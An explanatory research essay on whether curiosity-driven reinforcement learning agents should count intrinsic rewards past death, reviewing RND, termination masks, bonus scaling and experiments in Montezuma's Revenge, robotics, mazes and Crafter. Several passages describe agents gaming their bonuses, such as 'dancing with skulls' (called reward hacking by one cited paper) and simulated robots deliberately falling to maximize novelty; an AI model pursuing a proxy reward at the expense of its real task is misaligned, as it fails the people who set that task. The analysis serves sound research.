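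On Hopper, a one-legged robot, an agent that did not treat falls as endings learned the wrong behaviour. The original reward is 1 for each step without a fall, plus the forward speed, minus a penalty for effort. Diving forwards is faster than hopping, so the agent learned to dive, fall, restart and dive again. In most runs its average reward was higher than that of an agent that did treat falls as endings, but between resets it collected less than the 1,000 or so that a robot gets for standing still.

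The researchers removed the constant reward and added a penalty of 500 for each fall. They did the same for three other robots, with penalties of 100, 50 and 50. The agents then performed about as well as ones with a termination mask.

These penalties are set by hand, and they differ tenfold between robots. The original Hopper task also penalized termination by a hand-set amount, but implicitly. With a mask, its reward of 1 per step acts as a survival bonus worth up to 100 at γ = 0.99. Removing the mask forced the researchers to state the penalty explicitly.

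The size of the penalty for a fall can be based on how long a reset takes. A simulated reset is instantaneous, but a real robot collects no reward while someone picks it up. If it normally collects 2 per step, a penalty of 500 equals 250 steps of lost reward, ignoring discounting, and an engineer can compare that with the actual reset time. The purest version of this approach would leave the robot on the ground until it learned to stand up. The study does not include this version, because with the existing rewards it would be much harder and perhaps impossible.

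The study also tested RND, adding its bonus to the task reward and letting both continue through restarts. On a robot arm that had to reach a series of targets, most runs without scheduled resets failed or learned much more slowly, apparently because the arm stayed in one place for long periods. The RND bonus recovered the lost performance on this task and on another with a four-legged robot in a narrow corridor. In the median run, RND was slower on both tasks than the researchers' own method, which normalises activity inside the networks and makes the agent act more randomly whenever its performance stalls.

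Agents with the RND bonus also learned successfully on Hopper and a two-legged walker, where falls incurred penalties. An agent can therefore learn with both unmasked curiosity and an explicit penalty for failure. The study did not include a masked RND agent or report how often the robots fell, so it cannot show whether masking would have been safer.

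## Does continuing past death make agents explore more?

In Montezuma's Revenge, a curious agent found more rooms when its intrinsic returns continued past death. Burda and colleagues tested this in 2018 by training the same agent with and without the termination mask on its bonuses. The difference was clear when the agent received no points and smaller when it did. These two experiments are still the main direct evidence on the question.

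### Curiosity without points

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms, and every new game starts in the same one. In most of their experiments, Burda and colleagues ran 128 copies of the game at once, and each copy played 30,000 stretches of 128 steps. At four frames per step, that comes to 1.97 billion frames, or a little over a year of continuous play. With probability 0.25, the game repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. These "sticky actions" stop an agent from succeeding by memorising a sequence of button presses, but they also mean that even a well-trained agent might die at a difficult jump.

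In the first experiment, the agent trained on curiosity bonuses alone. Burda and colleagues counted the rooms it found over the whole of training and tracked its mean score per game, but the agent had access to neither number. The score is an imperfect measure of exploration. It is informative because the agent has to pick up objects that give points, such as keys, to get into new rooms. But once the agent has picked up an object many times, doing so again earns it little bonus, so it may stop picking that object up.

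The unmasked agent did best on both measures. It found more rooms with γ_I = 0.999 than with γ_I = 0.99, and one run at the higher setting found 21. The best score was 6,700 in four of the five runs at that setting. The pseudo-count agent that had set the record in 2016, which was trained on points, explored 15 rooms and had a best score of 6,600.

Burda and colleagues had already seen agents explore better with the non-episodic return in preliminary experiments without points. The published comparison therefore confirms an effect they already knew about, so the argument about Alice is more an explanation of that effect than a prediction.

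### Adding points

In the second experiment, the agent received points as well as bonuses. The return from points always ended at game over, while the return from bonuses either ended there or continued past it. Both returns used a discount factor of 0.99. Burda and colleagues tested their standard policy and a recurrent one, which has a memory.

The standard and recurrent policies both found more rooms without the mask on bonuses, but their mean scores were about the same either way. The difference in rooms was smaller than in the experiment without points. It was also smaller for the standard policy than for the recurrent one, whose results were less stable.

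An agent can find more rooms without scoring more because the room count covers all of training, while the score is an average over games. If an agent reaches a distant room in one game out of 200, that adds a full room to its count but almost nothing to its mean score. In this experiment, removing the mask helped agents find more rooms but did not improve their mean score.

The unmasked agent needs two value heads, but the second head is unlikely to explain the extra rooms, because it did not help when both streams stopped at game over. Burda and colleagues had reasons to expect a second head to help by itself, since it gives the network an extra training signal and separates the points, whose rules never change, from the bonuses, which keep shrinking.

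### Discount factors

Burda and colleagues then varied the discount factors in agents that received points. Raising γ_E from 0.99 to 0.999, with γ_I at 0.99, greatly improved performance. Performance got worse when they also raised γ_I to 0.999.

The second result conflicts with the experiment without points, as Burda and colleagues acknowledge, but they are inconsistent about how large the conflict is. When they discuss the discount factors, they write that raising γ_I had made no significant difference to the agent without points, but when they describe that earlier experiment, they report that the agent found more rooms with the higher γ_I.

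They do not explain the conflict. Part of the answer may lie in how the program scales the bonuses. It divides them by the standard deviation of the intrinsic return, and that standard deviation grows with γ_I because the return adds up bonuses over a longer period. If bonuses varied independently from step to step with standard deviation σ, the divisor would be

σ / √(1 − γ_I²)

This is about 7.1σ at γ_I = 0.99 and 22.4σ at γ_I = 0.999, so each bonus would shrink to about a third of its size. The change in scale should matter little to an agent trained on bonuses alone. For an agent that also receives points, each bonus would lose about two-thirds of its weight relative to a point. Repeating the experiment with a larger coefficient on the bonuses would show whether this lower weight is what hurt the agent.

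Returns over a longer horizon are also harder to learn when rewards keep changing. By the time the intrinsic value head has learned to predict a bonus 1,000 steps away, the bonus may have shrunk.

A higher γ_I should matter for the mask because it discounts intrinsic rewards less when the agent must walk a long way back to them after a game over. The room counts are consistent with this but don't isolate the effect, since a higher γ_I also makes distant rooms more attractive within a single game.

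### How far the result can be trusted

A footnote in the paper gives a reason to be careful with all of these comparisons. The discount-factor results for the standard policy were averages over five runs. When Burda and colleagues later ran the best setting with ten random seeds, they found a large discrepancy. They think this is probably because results on this game depend heavily on discrete choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room, which produces many outliers. The earlier runs also used an older version of the code. Burda and colleagues recommend that later researchers compare against the newer results.

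To estimate how much noise such a choice could produce, suppose a run that turns one way finds 20 rooms, a run that turns the other way finds 10, and each turn is equally likely. If two groups of five runs had identical settings, their average room counts would differ by four or more about 34% of the time. With ten runs in each group, this would happen about 12% of the time.

Chance alone doesn't explain the main result very well, because the unmasked agent did better on both measures without points and found more rooms with both kinds of policy when it had points. The least certain of these findings is the small gap for the standard policy with points, which is also the setup closest to how people use RND.

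The mask comparison set γ_E to 0.99, whereas RND's default is 0.999, and changing γ_E can reverse other results. Burda and colleagues found that the recurrent policy did worse than the standard one at γ_E = 0.99 but better at 0.999, for every number of parallel games they tried. A higher γ_E might also shrink the effect of the mask. A point 300 steps away is worth 0.05 at γ_E = 0.99 and 0.74 at 0.999, so at the default setting the agent has more reason to stay alive, regardless of how death affects its bonuses.

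The paper's best-known scores do not show whether continuing past death makes agents explore more, because they include no masked agent for comparison. RND averaged 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge, against 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. A recurrent agent trained on 1,024 parallel games averaged 10,070. In a longer experiment with 32 parallel games, one run visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once, with a score of 17,500. All of these agents used the unmasked return, as did the agents with rival bonuses, such as the error in predicting the next screen. The scores show that RND's bonus works well with an unmasked return.

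Montezuma's Revenge also favours the unmasked return. The agent dies often, but each new game uses the same map, so anything it hasn't found is still there. The result may not carry over to games where the map changes or where the agent must travel very far after each death to reach anything new.

Even on this game, counting bonuses from later games did not solve the hardest exploration problem. The last room of the first level lies behind two locked doors. There are fewer keys than doors, so the agent has to leave two easier doors closed, although opening them would earn it points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the agent did not get enough curiosity bonus for saving its keys and rarely found this strategy by chance. They conclude that RND handles local decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that coordinate choices over a long time.

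The experiments also don't establish why the masked agent explored less. It may have done so because a game over deprived it of real discoveries in later games. Or it may have avoided dying so that it could keep earning the small leftover bonus on familiar screens. Researchers could test this by scaling the bonuses so that the most familiar screens gave nothing. If the masked agent then caught up, the leftover bonus would be the cause, and the designer could fix the problem without removing the mask.

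### What programmers did with the choice

Burda and colleagues recommended using unmasked bonuses, two value heads and two discount factors together. Later software and research often used only some of them.

*RND*, from the open-source reinforcement learning library DI-engine, explains the reasons for all three original choices and then states that the library's version omits them "for simplicity". That version adds the bonus to the task reward and trains on the sum.

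DI-engine's tests in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, suggest a possible drawback of this. The only reward in these worlds is at most 1 and comes from reaching a goal, which ends the episode. The agent could not learn to reach the goal until the programmers multiplied that reward by a large factor. In a harder layout with four rooms, a factor of 1,000 worked much better than 100. The programmers attribute this to the size of the accumulated bonuses, which they expect to be larger in longer episodes.

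The mask may be part of the problem. DI-engine rescales each batch of bonuses to run from 0 to 1, so the least familiar screen in a batch always earns 1, even if the agent knows it well. If the scaled bonuses average 0.3, an agent that keeps wandering at γ = 0.99 can expect a discounted total of up to 30. With the mask, it gives up all of that when it reaches a goal worth at most 1. Without the mask, it would lose only the difference between the bonuses from wandering on and those from starting again. The large multiplier could therefore be offsetting a loss that the mask created, although the DI-engine experiments did not include an unmasked version.

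The game engine company Unity made the opposite choice in ML-Agents, its toolkit for training agents in games. In *Added Reward Providers for Torch (#4280)*, each type of reward has its own value estimate and a setting called "ignore_done". The setting is off by default, so rewards stop counting at the end of an episode. It is on for the curiosity reward, which is based on predicting the next state, so that reward keeps counting across episodes.

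Unity's reason for the setting is also different. According to one comment in the code, it serves to "mitigate the positive bias in rewards with no natural end", and another mentions a "survivor bonus". Unity was therefore guarding against the caution that leftover bonuses cause in a masked agent. That reason would still apply if counting later bonuses did nothing for exploration.

The four implementations in the table differ in how they handle the same few decisions. The last row describes the study of robots without scheduled resets, which added the RND bonus to the task reward.

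| Implementation | Do bonuses count after a restart? | Value estimates | How it scales the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burda and colleagues | Yes | One for points, one for bonuses | Divides by the spread of intrinsic returns |
| DI-engine | No | One for the sum | Maps each batch to the range 0 to 1 |
| Unity (curiosity) | Yes | One for each type of reward | Multiplies by a fixed strength and caps the result at 1 |
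| *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* | Yes | One for the sum | Subtracts the running mean and divides by the spread of bonuses |

*When should agents explore?* (2021) kept the second head for the RND bonus but used a discount factor of 0.997 for both streams. *PPO RND* keeps the original discount factors of 0.999 and 0.99.

CleanRL's attempt to reproduce the original result averaged 7,100 in a single run on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with the 8,152 that Burda and colleagues obtained from three runs. This supports the published score, but the attempt did not include a masked version. Each run takes about 250 hours, so comparing five masked runs with five unmasked ones would take about 2,500 hours of computing, which may help explain why researchers have been slow to repeat the experiment.

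Shorter runs are a poor substitute, because an experiment is unlikely to show whether the mask limits how much of the level agents find when they have barely started to explore it. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of curiosity bonus on Montezuma's Revenge after 100 million frames, about a twentieth of the original length. RND did best, with a mean score of 160, and an agent without a bonus scored 43.

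### Two heads in a maze

The paper that introduced *RLeXplore*, a library of eight curiosity methods, examines which implementation details affect their performance. In an experiment on value heads, Yuan and colleagues compared agents that learned one value for the sum of task reward and bonus with agents that learned a separate value for each. The task, Procgen-Maze, was to find a goal in a maze that stayed the same in one version and varied between episodes in the other.

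In the fixed maze, an agent without a bonus never found the goal. Some of the curious agents with a single value head found it occasionally, and they did much better with two value heads. In the varying mazes, the agent without a bonus reached the goal about half the time, and the curious agents did not clearly beat it. Yuan and colleagues conclude that two heads are better in both versions, though the evidence is stronger in the fixed maze.

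Burda and colleagues found the opposite on Montezuma's Revenge, where a second value head brought no benefit. Yuan and colleagues suggest that adding the rewards together blurs the agent's value function. That could matter more in a maze with a single goal than in a game where the agent picks up points along the way.

If an agent with a single value uses the mask, it loses all its future bonuses when it reaches the goal. An agent with two heads can avoid that loss by leaving its bonuses unmasked. Yuan and colleagues do not specify whether their two-head agent did this, so the improvement might come from the separate heads, the missing mask, or both. Running the two-head agent with and without the mask would show which, and would take far less compute than the same test on Montezuma's Revenge.

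Programmers who use *RLeXplore* may never encounter the choice between episodic and non-episodic intrinsic returns. One line of its example code for use with CleanRL adds the bonuses to the task rewards before the agent learns from them, so the program can no longer treat one as episodic and the other as non-episodic.

### Scaling a return that never ends

The unmasked return also complicates rescaling the bonuses, which RND has to do because the raw error can be large in one game and tiny in another. RND divides the bonuses by a number that depends on the spread of intrinsic returns, but a return that continues past game over has no last term, so the program can never finish summing it.

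Hare (2019) discusses this difficulty in *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*. Hare suspected that the obvious workaround, using the intrinsic head's own estimate of the return, would be unstable because the bonuses come from a network that keeps changing. The workaround is also circular, since the head learns from bonuses that the program has already scaled.

Hare instead used a sum that looks backwards. At each step, the program keeps a running total C of past bonuses, in which older ones count for less:

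C_t = i_t + γ_I × C_{t−1}

If the first three bonuses are 1, 0 and 2 and γ_I is 0.99, the totals are 1, 0.99 and about 2.98. The program then divides each bonus by the standard deviation of these totals.

A backward sum can replace a forward one here because only the sum's standard deviation matters. If the statistics of the bonuses do not change over time, the two sums have exactly the same standard deviation, since each applies the same weights to a similar sequence. Real bonuses fade, but at γ_I = 0.99 a bonus from 500 steps ago has a weight of less than 1%. Each copy of the game in the main RND experiments ran for 3.84 million steps, so the bonuses fade little within the period that the sum covers.

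A user reported that CleanRL got this calculation wrong by looping over the wrong dimension of its data, and proposed a correction. The original program keeps a running total of bonuses over time for each copy of the game, but CleanRL's version reportedly added up bonuses across different copies. Bonuses from neighbouring steps of one game tend to be similar, so their total should vary more than a total taken across separate games. The mistake would therefore make the divisor too small and the bonuses too large.

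Yuan and colleagues found that, with almost all of their eight methods, agents failed to explore unless the bonuses were scaled in some way. On Super Mario Bros., mapping the bonuses to the range from 0 to 1 was more reliable than dividing by a running standard deviation. RND seems to be an exception, since their best settings for it used no scaling on either Super Mario Bros. or a MiniGrid task. Unity's *Random Network Distillation for Torch (#4473)* also leaves the reward unnormalised.

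A programmer who uses the mask has to be especially careful about scaling the bonuses. DI-engine's code scales them to the range from 0 to 1, but its description in one place says they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A programmer who followed that description and used DI-engine's mask would produce many negative bonuses, which the agent could avoid by ending the episode.

### Recent studies of "episodic" exploration

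A direct repeat of the comparison is hard to find in work from 2024 to 2026, though someone may well have run one. Many recent papers compare "episodic" exploration with the alternatives, but they use "episodic" to mean a novelty memory that the program clears between episodes.

Malegaonkar and colleagues, for example, test two bonuses of this kind. One, NovelD, uses RND's lifelong error but rewards the agent only when the error rises from one step to the next, and only on its first visit to a state in that episode. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) adds a bonus based on visit counts that return to zero at every reset. Over 20 runs, this bonus did not consistently help agents transfer what they had learned to new tasks. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews earlier experiments on curiosity, and those it lists under "global" and "episodic"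 also concern the bonus.

A result in favour of episodic bonuses is therefore no evidence for masking the return.

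## Does continuing past death make agents take more fatal risks?

According to the threshold formula, a curious agent should accept worse odds at a dangerous jump when its intrinsic return continues past a game over. No published study appears to have tested this by training the same curious agent with and without the mask and counting how often each version dies.

Burda and colleagues trained agents with episodic and non-episodic intrinsic returns on Montezuma's Revenge, but they reported the results as rooms found and scores. An agent can find more rooms either by risking difficult jumps repeatedly until one succeeds or by surviving longer and walking further, so the room count doesn't show whether it took more fatal risks.

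The scores are weak evidence on whether the unmasked agent died early more often. Points accumulate until the game is over, so an agent that lost its lives early should have a lower average score. The unmasked agent averaged more points than the masked one when both trained without points, and about the same when both trained with points. A large increase in early deaths therefore seems unlikely, but a moderate increase could leave the average score unchanged or higher if the agent also found better routes to the treasure.

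Counting deaths wouldn't show which agent takes more fatal risks. An agent that gets deeper into the game meets more hazards, and may die more often without being any more likely to take a given risk. A better test would put an episodic and a non-episodic agent on the same ledge, with the same chance of falling, and record how often each one jumps.

The closest evidence to a direct count comes from Wan and colleagues' simulated robots. In most tests, the robots reset more often when their returns included rewards from after a reset. But those robots had no curiosity bonus, and a curious agent restarts in the part of the game it knows best.

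### The dull restart

In the *Large-Scale Study*, agents trained on curiosity alone avoided dying, even though their returns continued past death. Burda and colleagues explain that a game over sends the agent back to the opening, which it has seen many times and can predict well. The bonus was the error in predicting the next screen, so the agent earned little of it there.

Breakout is a clear example. Each brick the ball knocks out changes the pattern of those remaining, and a long run of hits produces patterns that the agent has rarely or never seen. When the agent runs out of lives, the wall returns to the same full pattern that started every earlier game. Staying alive therefore brings more intrinsic reward than restarting, and the agent scores points even though it isn't rewarded for them.

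The researchers also had curiosity-driven agents control both paddles in two-player Pong. The score is uninformative when the same program plays both sides, so they tracked episode length instead. Rallies grew longer during training until they reached a limit of the software emulating the Atari console. The emulator then began cycling randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agents' actions, which wrecked the policy.

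Pong provides less evidence than Breakout about the effect of death. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points. Every missed ball before that leads to a new serve within the same game, so a termination mask would have no effect there. The long rallies show that curious agents preferred keeping the ball in play to another serve. This is the same preference for the unfamiliar over the familiar, but an agent trained with a termination mask could easily have learned it too.

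Every agent in the study used the unmasked return, so there was no episodic control group. The results show that removing the mask does not make agents indifferent to death. Without a control group, they can't show whether these agents died more often than masked agents would have, though the threshold formula predicts that they did.

The evidence that the agents avoided dying is also fairly informal, consisting of Burda and colleagues' observations of the agents, along with scores and episode lengths. Curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 70% or 75% of the 48 Atari games, depending on how the program encoded the screen. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random play. Scores in many Atari games tend to rise with survival, but they also rise with skill.

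### Bonuses near danger

Other observations suggest the opposite. Burda and colleagues plotted the RND bonus over one game of Montezuma's Revenge, the first in which the agent picked up the torch. Four of the spikes they labelled coincide with the loss of a life, and one of these also coincides with picking up the torch. Eight coincide with a narrow escape from an enemy. The agent had already experienced most of these events several times, but they still earned a bonus.

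Losing a life can therefore bring intrinsic reward, although in this game close calls account for twice as many reward spikes. A masked agent with the same predictor would have received the same spikes, because losing a life does not end the episode.

Burda and colleagues also noticed a habit they called "dancing with skulls". Once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often settled into playing with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another Atari game.

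Their tentative explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach and so make up little of the agent's past experience. The predictor therefore has few examples of them to learn from, and its error stays higher there than in safe states.

If this is right, the bonus alone could produce the dancing. Suppose a quiet platform pays a bonus of 1 per step. Hopping over a skull pays x per step, with a 0.5% chance of a game over each time. At γ_I = 0.99, staying on the platform forever is worth 100. With the mask, hopping is worth

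x / (1 − 0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 67x

so the masked agent prefers the skull if x is above about 1.5. Without the mask, and with 100 steps of dull walking after each game over before the hopping can resume, it is worth about 76x. The unmasked agent prefers the skull if x is above about 1.3. If the skull pays twice as much as the platform, both agents dance.

The convention matters more when the hazard is deadlier. With a 5% chance of a game over per step, the masked agent needs x above about 6.0, while the unmasked agent needs x above about 4.1. The effect of the mask should therefore be easier to see around very dangerous objects, because mildly dangerous ones may attract both agents.

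The timing of the habit doesn't show that the non-episodic return causes it either. An agent that has already taken every point it can reliably get has little extrinsic return left to lose by dying, whether its intrinsic return is episodic or not. In Pitfall!, where RND never found a positive reward, the agent had almost no extrinsic return to lose from the start. The dancing agent also mostly survives. Burda and colleagues describe it jumping over the skull, but they do not report how often it failed.

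*Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) treats the dancing as reward hacking, in which an agent pursues an added reward at the expense of the real task. That seems slightly too harsh, because the agent began to dance only after it had collected the points it knew about. It did lose whatever it might have found by exploring further.

They are more convincing when they complain that researchers mostly track rewards over time and seldom check how a bonus changes what agents do. They recorded where agents spent their time on small maps with doors and keys, then compared each curious agent with one that had no bonus. A score of 0 means that the two agents divided their time between positions in the same way, and 2 means that they had no positions in common. Three ordinary bonuses gave averages between 0.27 and 0.99 across four maps. These experiments involved no hazards,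 but the same measurement on Montezuma's Revenge could show whether unmasked agents spend more time beside skulls than masked ones.

### Curious agents that fell on purpose

One study, *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), reports how often curious agents die or fall. It trains an agent to seek familiar situations instead of new ones. At each step, the method estimates how likely the current state is, given the states the agent has already visited in that episode, and gives likelier states a higher reward. The study compares this agent with two that seek novelty, one using RND and the other using the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards errors in predicting the next state.

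In Tetris, the agent that avoided surprise learned to play almost perfectly, with no deaths by the end of training. The curious agents built more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse over time.

In one task, a simulated humanoid robot started off sliding towards a cliff. In another, it stood on a pedestal while random forces pushed it and objects flew at it. The agent that avoided surprise learned to brace itself at the edge of the cliff and to stay on the pedestal. The curious agents learned to jump off both, which Berseth and colleagues describe as "maximizing the variety (and quantity) of falls".

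Where the novelty is seems to explain why curious agents would jump off a cliff but stay alive in Breakout. A good Breakout player sees brick patterns that a bad one never reaches. A robot that balances well sees much the same thing at every step, while a falling robot tumbles through many different positions.

Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable if new and disruptive things happen without any skilful action by the agent. To measure this, they used entropy to compare how varied an agent's states were with a random agent's. RND raised this measure over random play by only 1.5 ± 2.7 in Tetris, but by 17.2 in Berzerk, an Atari maze game. Where random play already produces plenty of variety, curiosity gives an agent little incentive to learn to stay alive.

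This is strong evidence that curiosity can make an agent reckless, but it doesn't show that continuing returns past death is the cause. Berseth and colleagues varied the reward but did not compare different treatments of death. If falling yields more reward than standing still, an agent whose returns are masked at death would jump too.

A novelty bonus did not always lead to more falls. On a treadmill that carried the robot backwards, the agent that avoided surprise did not learn a good walking gait without a novelty bonus. Adding the bonus helped it walk better and stay on longer. The robot had another reward that encouraged it to stay upright, much as points may have preserved useful behaviour in Montezuma's Revenge.

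### When a restart brings a new level

Restarting discourages an unmasked agent from dying only if the opening is familiar. Many newer environments generate a different level for every episode, so a game over may lead somewhere more interesting than the place where the agent died.

Suppose the bonus in a fresh level starts at 1 per step and falls by 0.5% with every step the agent takes there. Finding something fatal takes 10 steps, which earn no bonus. At γ_I = 0.99, the best plan for an unmasked agent is to explore for about 68 steps and then seek death, although the bonus in the current level is still about 0.71 per step. A masked agent should never do this, because it counts no bonus after death and so does better with any bonus above zero.

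The example assumes that the agent earns the full bonus again at every new level, which depends on the novelty memory. If that memory starts empty each episode, the agent earns the bonus again even at an old level. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) points out that when visit counts reset to zero at the end of every episode, the initial states always give a higher reward. In the paper's example, a chain of states, the agent forgets that it has visited the middle states and never learns to reach the last one.

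The remedy in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* is to clear the counts at random, with a fixed probability at each step. A discount factor of γ_I implies a "life expectancy" of 1/(1 − γ_I) steps, or 100 steps at γ_I = 0.99, and the program should not clear the counts more often than that. The purpose was to improve exploration, but the method would also remove one reason to die. The counts are as likely to clear while the agent stays alive as when it restarts, so dying no longer renews the bonuses by itself.

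With a lifelong memory such as RND's, the answer depends on how much one level resembles the next. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, tested this in mazes made of connected rooms. Their own bonus, also called RIDE, pays the agent for changing its surroundings. The program measures how far the agent's learned description of the scene moves with each action, then divides by the square root of the number of visits to the resulting state in that episode:

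bonus = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

Here φ is the learned description and N is the visit count, which starts again with each episode.

In one experiment, agents trained on bonuses alone for 50 million frames in a ten-room maze, with 200 steps per episode. Some agents had the same maze in every episode, and others had a new one each time. The table gives the furthest room they reached.

| Bonus | Same maze every episode | New maze every episode |
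| --- | --- | --- |
| RIDE | 10th | 10th |
| Visit counts | 9th | 4th |
| RND | 9th | 3rd |
| ICM | 6th | 2nd |

Nothing in these mazes can kill the agent, so the agents that stopped in the third or fourth room were not deliberately dying to reach a new maze. *Go Beyond Imagination* (Fu, Peng and Lee, 2023) argues that lifelong bonuses usually fail in difficult environments like these because the agent gets trapped around newly generated states. If so, the first rooms of a new maze still give much of their original bonus, and an unmasked agent in a more dangerous version might learn to die to reach them.

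However, Raileanu and Rocktäschel also found that the average RND bonus fell very low early in training on a twelve-room version, even though every episode had a new maze. On a seven-room version, RND gave almost the same bonus for opening a door (0.0032), turning (0.0031) and moving forward (0.0026). The predictor had apparently been trained on so many mazes that its error was low even on new ones. An agent with such a flat bonus has little to gain from a new maze, and would waste time by dying to get one.

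Agents should therefore take the most fatal risks when each new level is novel to the predictor but quickly learned. A game whose levels differ in colours, enemies and layout would be more likely to encourage such risks than one that rearranges the same grey walls.

In one test in *RIDE*, the agent had to cross a grid full of moving obstacles, and a collision ended the episode with a penalty of 1. The RIDE reward encourages changes in the scene, so chasing the obstacles could have earned large bonuses, but the agent learned to avoid them. Raileanu and Rocktäschel used episodic returns, which gave the agent a reason to avoid collisions in addition to the penalty. The test would have been much more demanding with non-episodic returns and no penalty.

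*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) provides indirect evidence from NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played. Agents playing as monks reached dungeon level 5.0 on average with the RND bonus and 4.2 without it. If the bonus had led agents to die early to see the opening of another dungeon, they would probably not have got deeper than agents without it. But the agents also received task reward, and average depth does not measure how often they died or why.

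### Dying into a new world in Crafter

Crafter is closer to the situation in question. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced it as a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. Every episode takes place in a new world with forests, lakes, caves and lava. The agent has to eat, drink and sleep, and zombies and skeletons attack it. An agent that does nothing eventually dies, whereas in many earlier environments it could survive by standing still. An episode ends when the agent's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

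Under the usual reward, the player gets 1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. It also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one recovered. Dying carries no further penalty.

Hafner also trained agents on curiosity alone, using either RND or Plan2Explore. If the RND agent followed the original design, its intrinsic return included the bonuses it expected in the next world. Hafner measured average return and a score that gives extra weight to rare achievements.

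| Agent | Score | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan2Explore | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| RND | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| Random actions | 1.6% | 2.1 |
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 |

The RND agent probably died fairly young in most episodes, judging by its average return of 0.7. A player starts with nine health points, so dying lowers the return by 0.9 in total, and an average return of 0.7 corresponds to about 1.6 achievements per episode. An agent that lived for a long time would have to find food and water and wake up safely after sleeping, all of which count as achievements. By the same calculation, random play produced about three achievements per episode.

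This is suggestive, but without a comparison between masked and unmasked versions, we cannot tell whether the agent died young because it was bad at surviving or because it preferred new worlds. Its return also varied a great deal, with a reported spread of 1.3.

Reporting the number of episodes that masked and unmasked agents played would be easy, and it would give a reasonable first estimate of how much the convention affects survival. Each agent played for a million steps, so one that always survived to the time limit would have played 100 episodes. A total well above 100 means that the agent died repeatedly.

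### Adults, children and agents

People restart games too. A later study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), compared adults, children and agents in a slightly modified version of the same environment, Crafter. The researchers recruited 24 adults aged 18 to 25 and 51 children aged 6 to 12. The game was too hard for the youngest children, and after further exclusions the analysis covered 26 children aged 8 or older.

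Participants watched a short video about the controls and then played for up to 20 minutes, with no goal and no visible score. Lidayan and colleagues made the days longer, removed five advanced actions that did not fit on the game controller, and added a "Game Over" screen so players would know when they had died. After each death, a player started in a new world with an empty inventory.

The agents trained for a million steps, with 13 runs of each of four kinds. One curious kind used NovelD, the RND-based bonus that Malegaonkar and colleagues also tested, and the other used APT, which rewards agents for visiting states that differ from one another. The third kind was rewarded for achievements and health, and the fourth acted at random.

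Adults did better than the curious agents on all five measures of exploration, including the share of each world they covered and the achievements they unlocked per episode. Adults also did better than children on every measure except breadth. The agent with the task reward came close to the adults on achievements per episode. The agents needed more than 100 times as much experience as people to reach similar performance.

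Lidayan and colleagues then looked for what might drive human exploration. In both adults and children, better exploration was associated with entropy, which here measures the variety of states a player has visited, and with empowerment, which measures how much a player's actions affect what happens next. It was not associated with information gain, which was based on the novelty of what a player observed. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas empowerment kept rising.

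These findings bear on death only indirectly. The program calculated entropy and empowerment from a player's whole session, so neither fell when the player died, just as knowledge survives death in Burda and colleagues' argument for the unmasked return. A player who learns how to make a pickaxe still knows how after a game over, but loses the pickaxe and the other tools that gave them influence over that world. People who care about control would therefore have a reason to stay alive that a pure novelty bonus leaves out.

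The study contains no survival analysis. The closest figure is the number of episodes per person, which ranged from 5 to 28. Players took about five steps per second, or about 6,000 steps in 20 minutes. This is well short of Crafter's usual limit of 10,000, so nearly every completed episode must have ended in death. Over the full 20 minutes, a person who played 28 episodes lived about 43 seconds per episode on average, and one who played five lived about four minutes.

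A short life could reflect poor skill, boredom or a wish to see another world, and the episode counts don't distinguish between these causes. Some of the children also stopped playing early. Lidayan and colleagues do not specify whether the agents' intrinsic return continued past death. They sampled 25 episodes from each agent's training to roughly match the human numbers, so the sample doesn't show how often the agents died.

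One player's remark in the transcripts is more relevant here than any of the statistics: "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die". Lidayan and colleagues quote it as an example of a stated goal, without describing what the player did next. This is curiosity about dying itself, like a bonus on the fatal step, and a person could feel it without caring about the next world. It should disappear after the first death or two.

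No one appears to have reported an agent that died in order to reach a new level. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the existing experiments were unlikely to reveal it. The agent could not die in the mazes that tested curiosity alone, the experiments with moving obstacles in *RIDE* used an episodic return, and the Crafter studies did not report death counts.

Researchers could run a more informative test in Crafter by training curious agents with and without the mask in two versions of the game. Death would lead to a new world in one version and back to the same world in the other. If unmasked agents died much more often only when the world changed, they would probably be dying to reach new worlds. If they died more often in both versions, the more likely explanation would be that dying forfeited less future reward.
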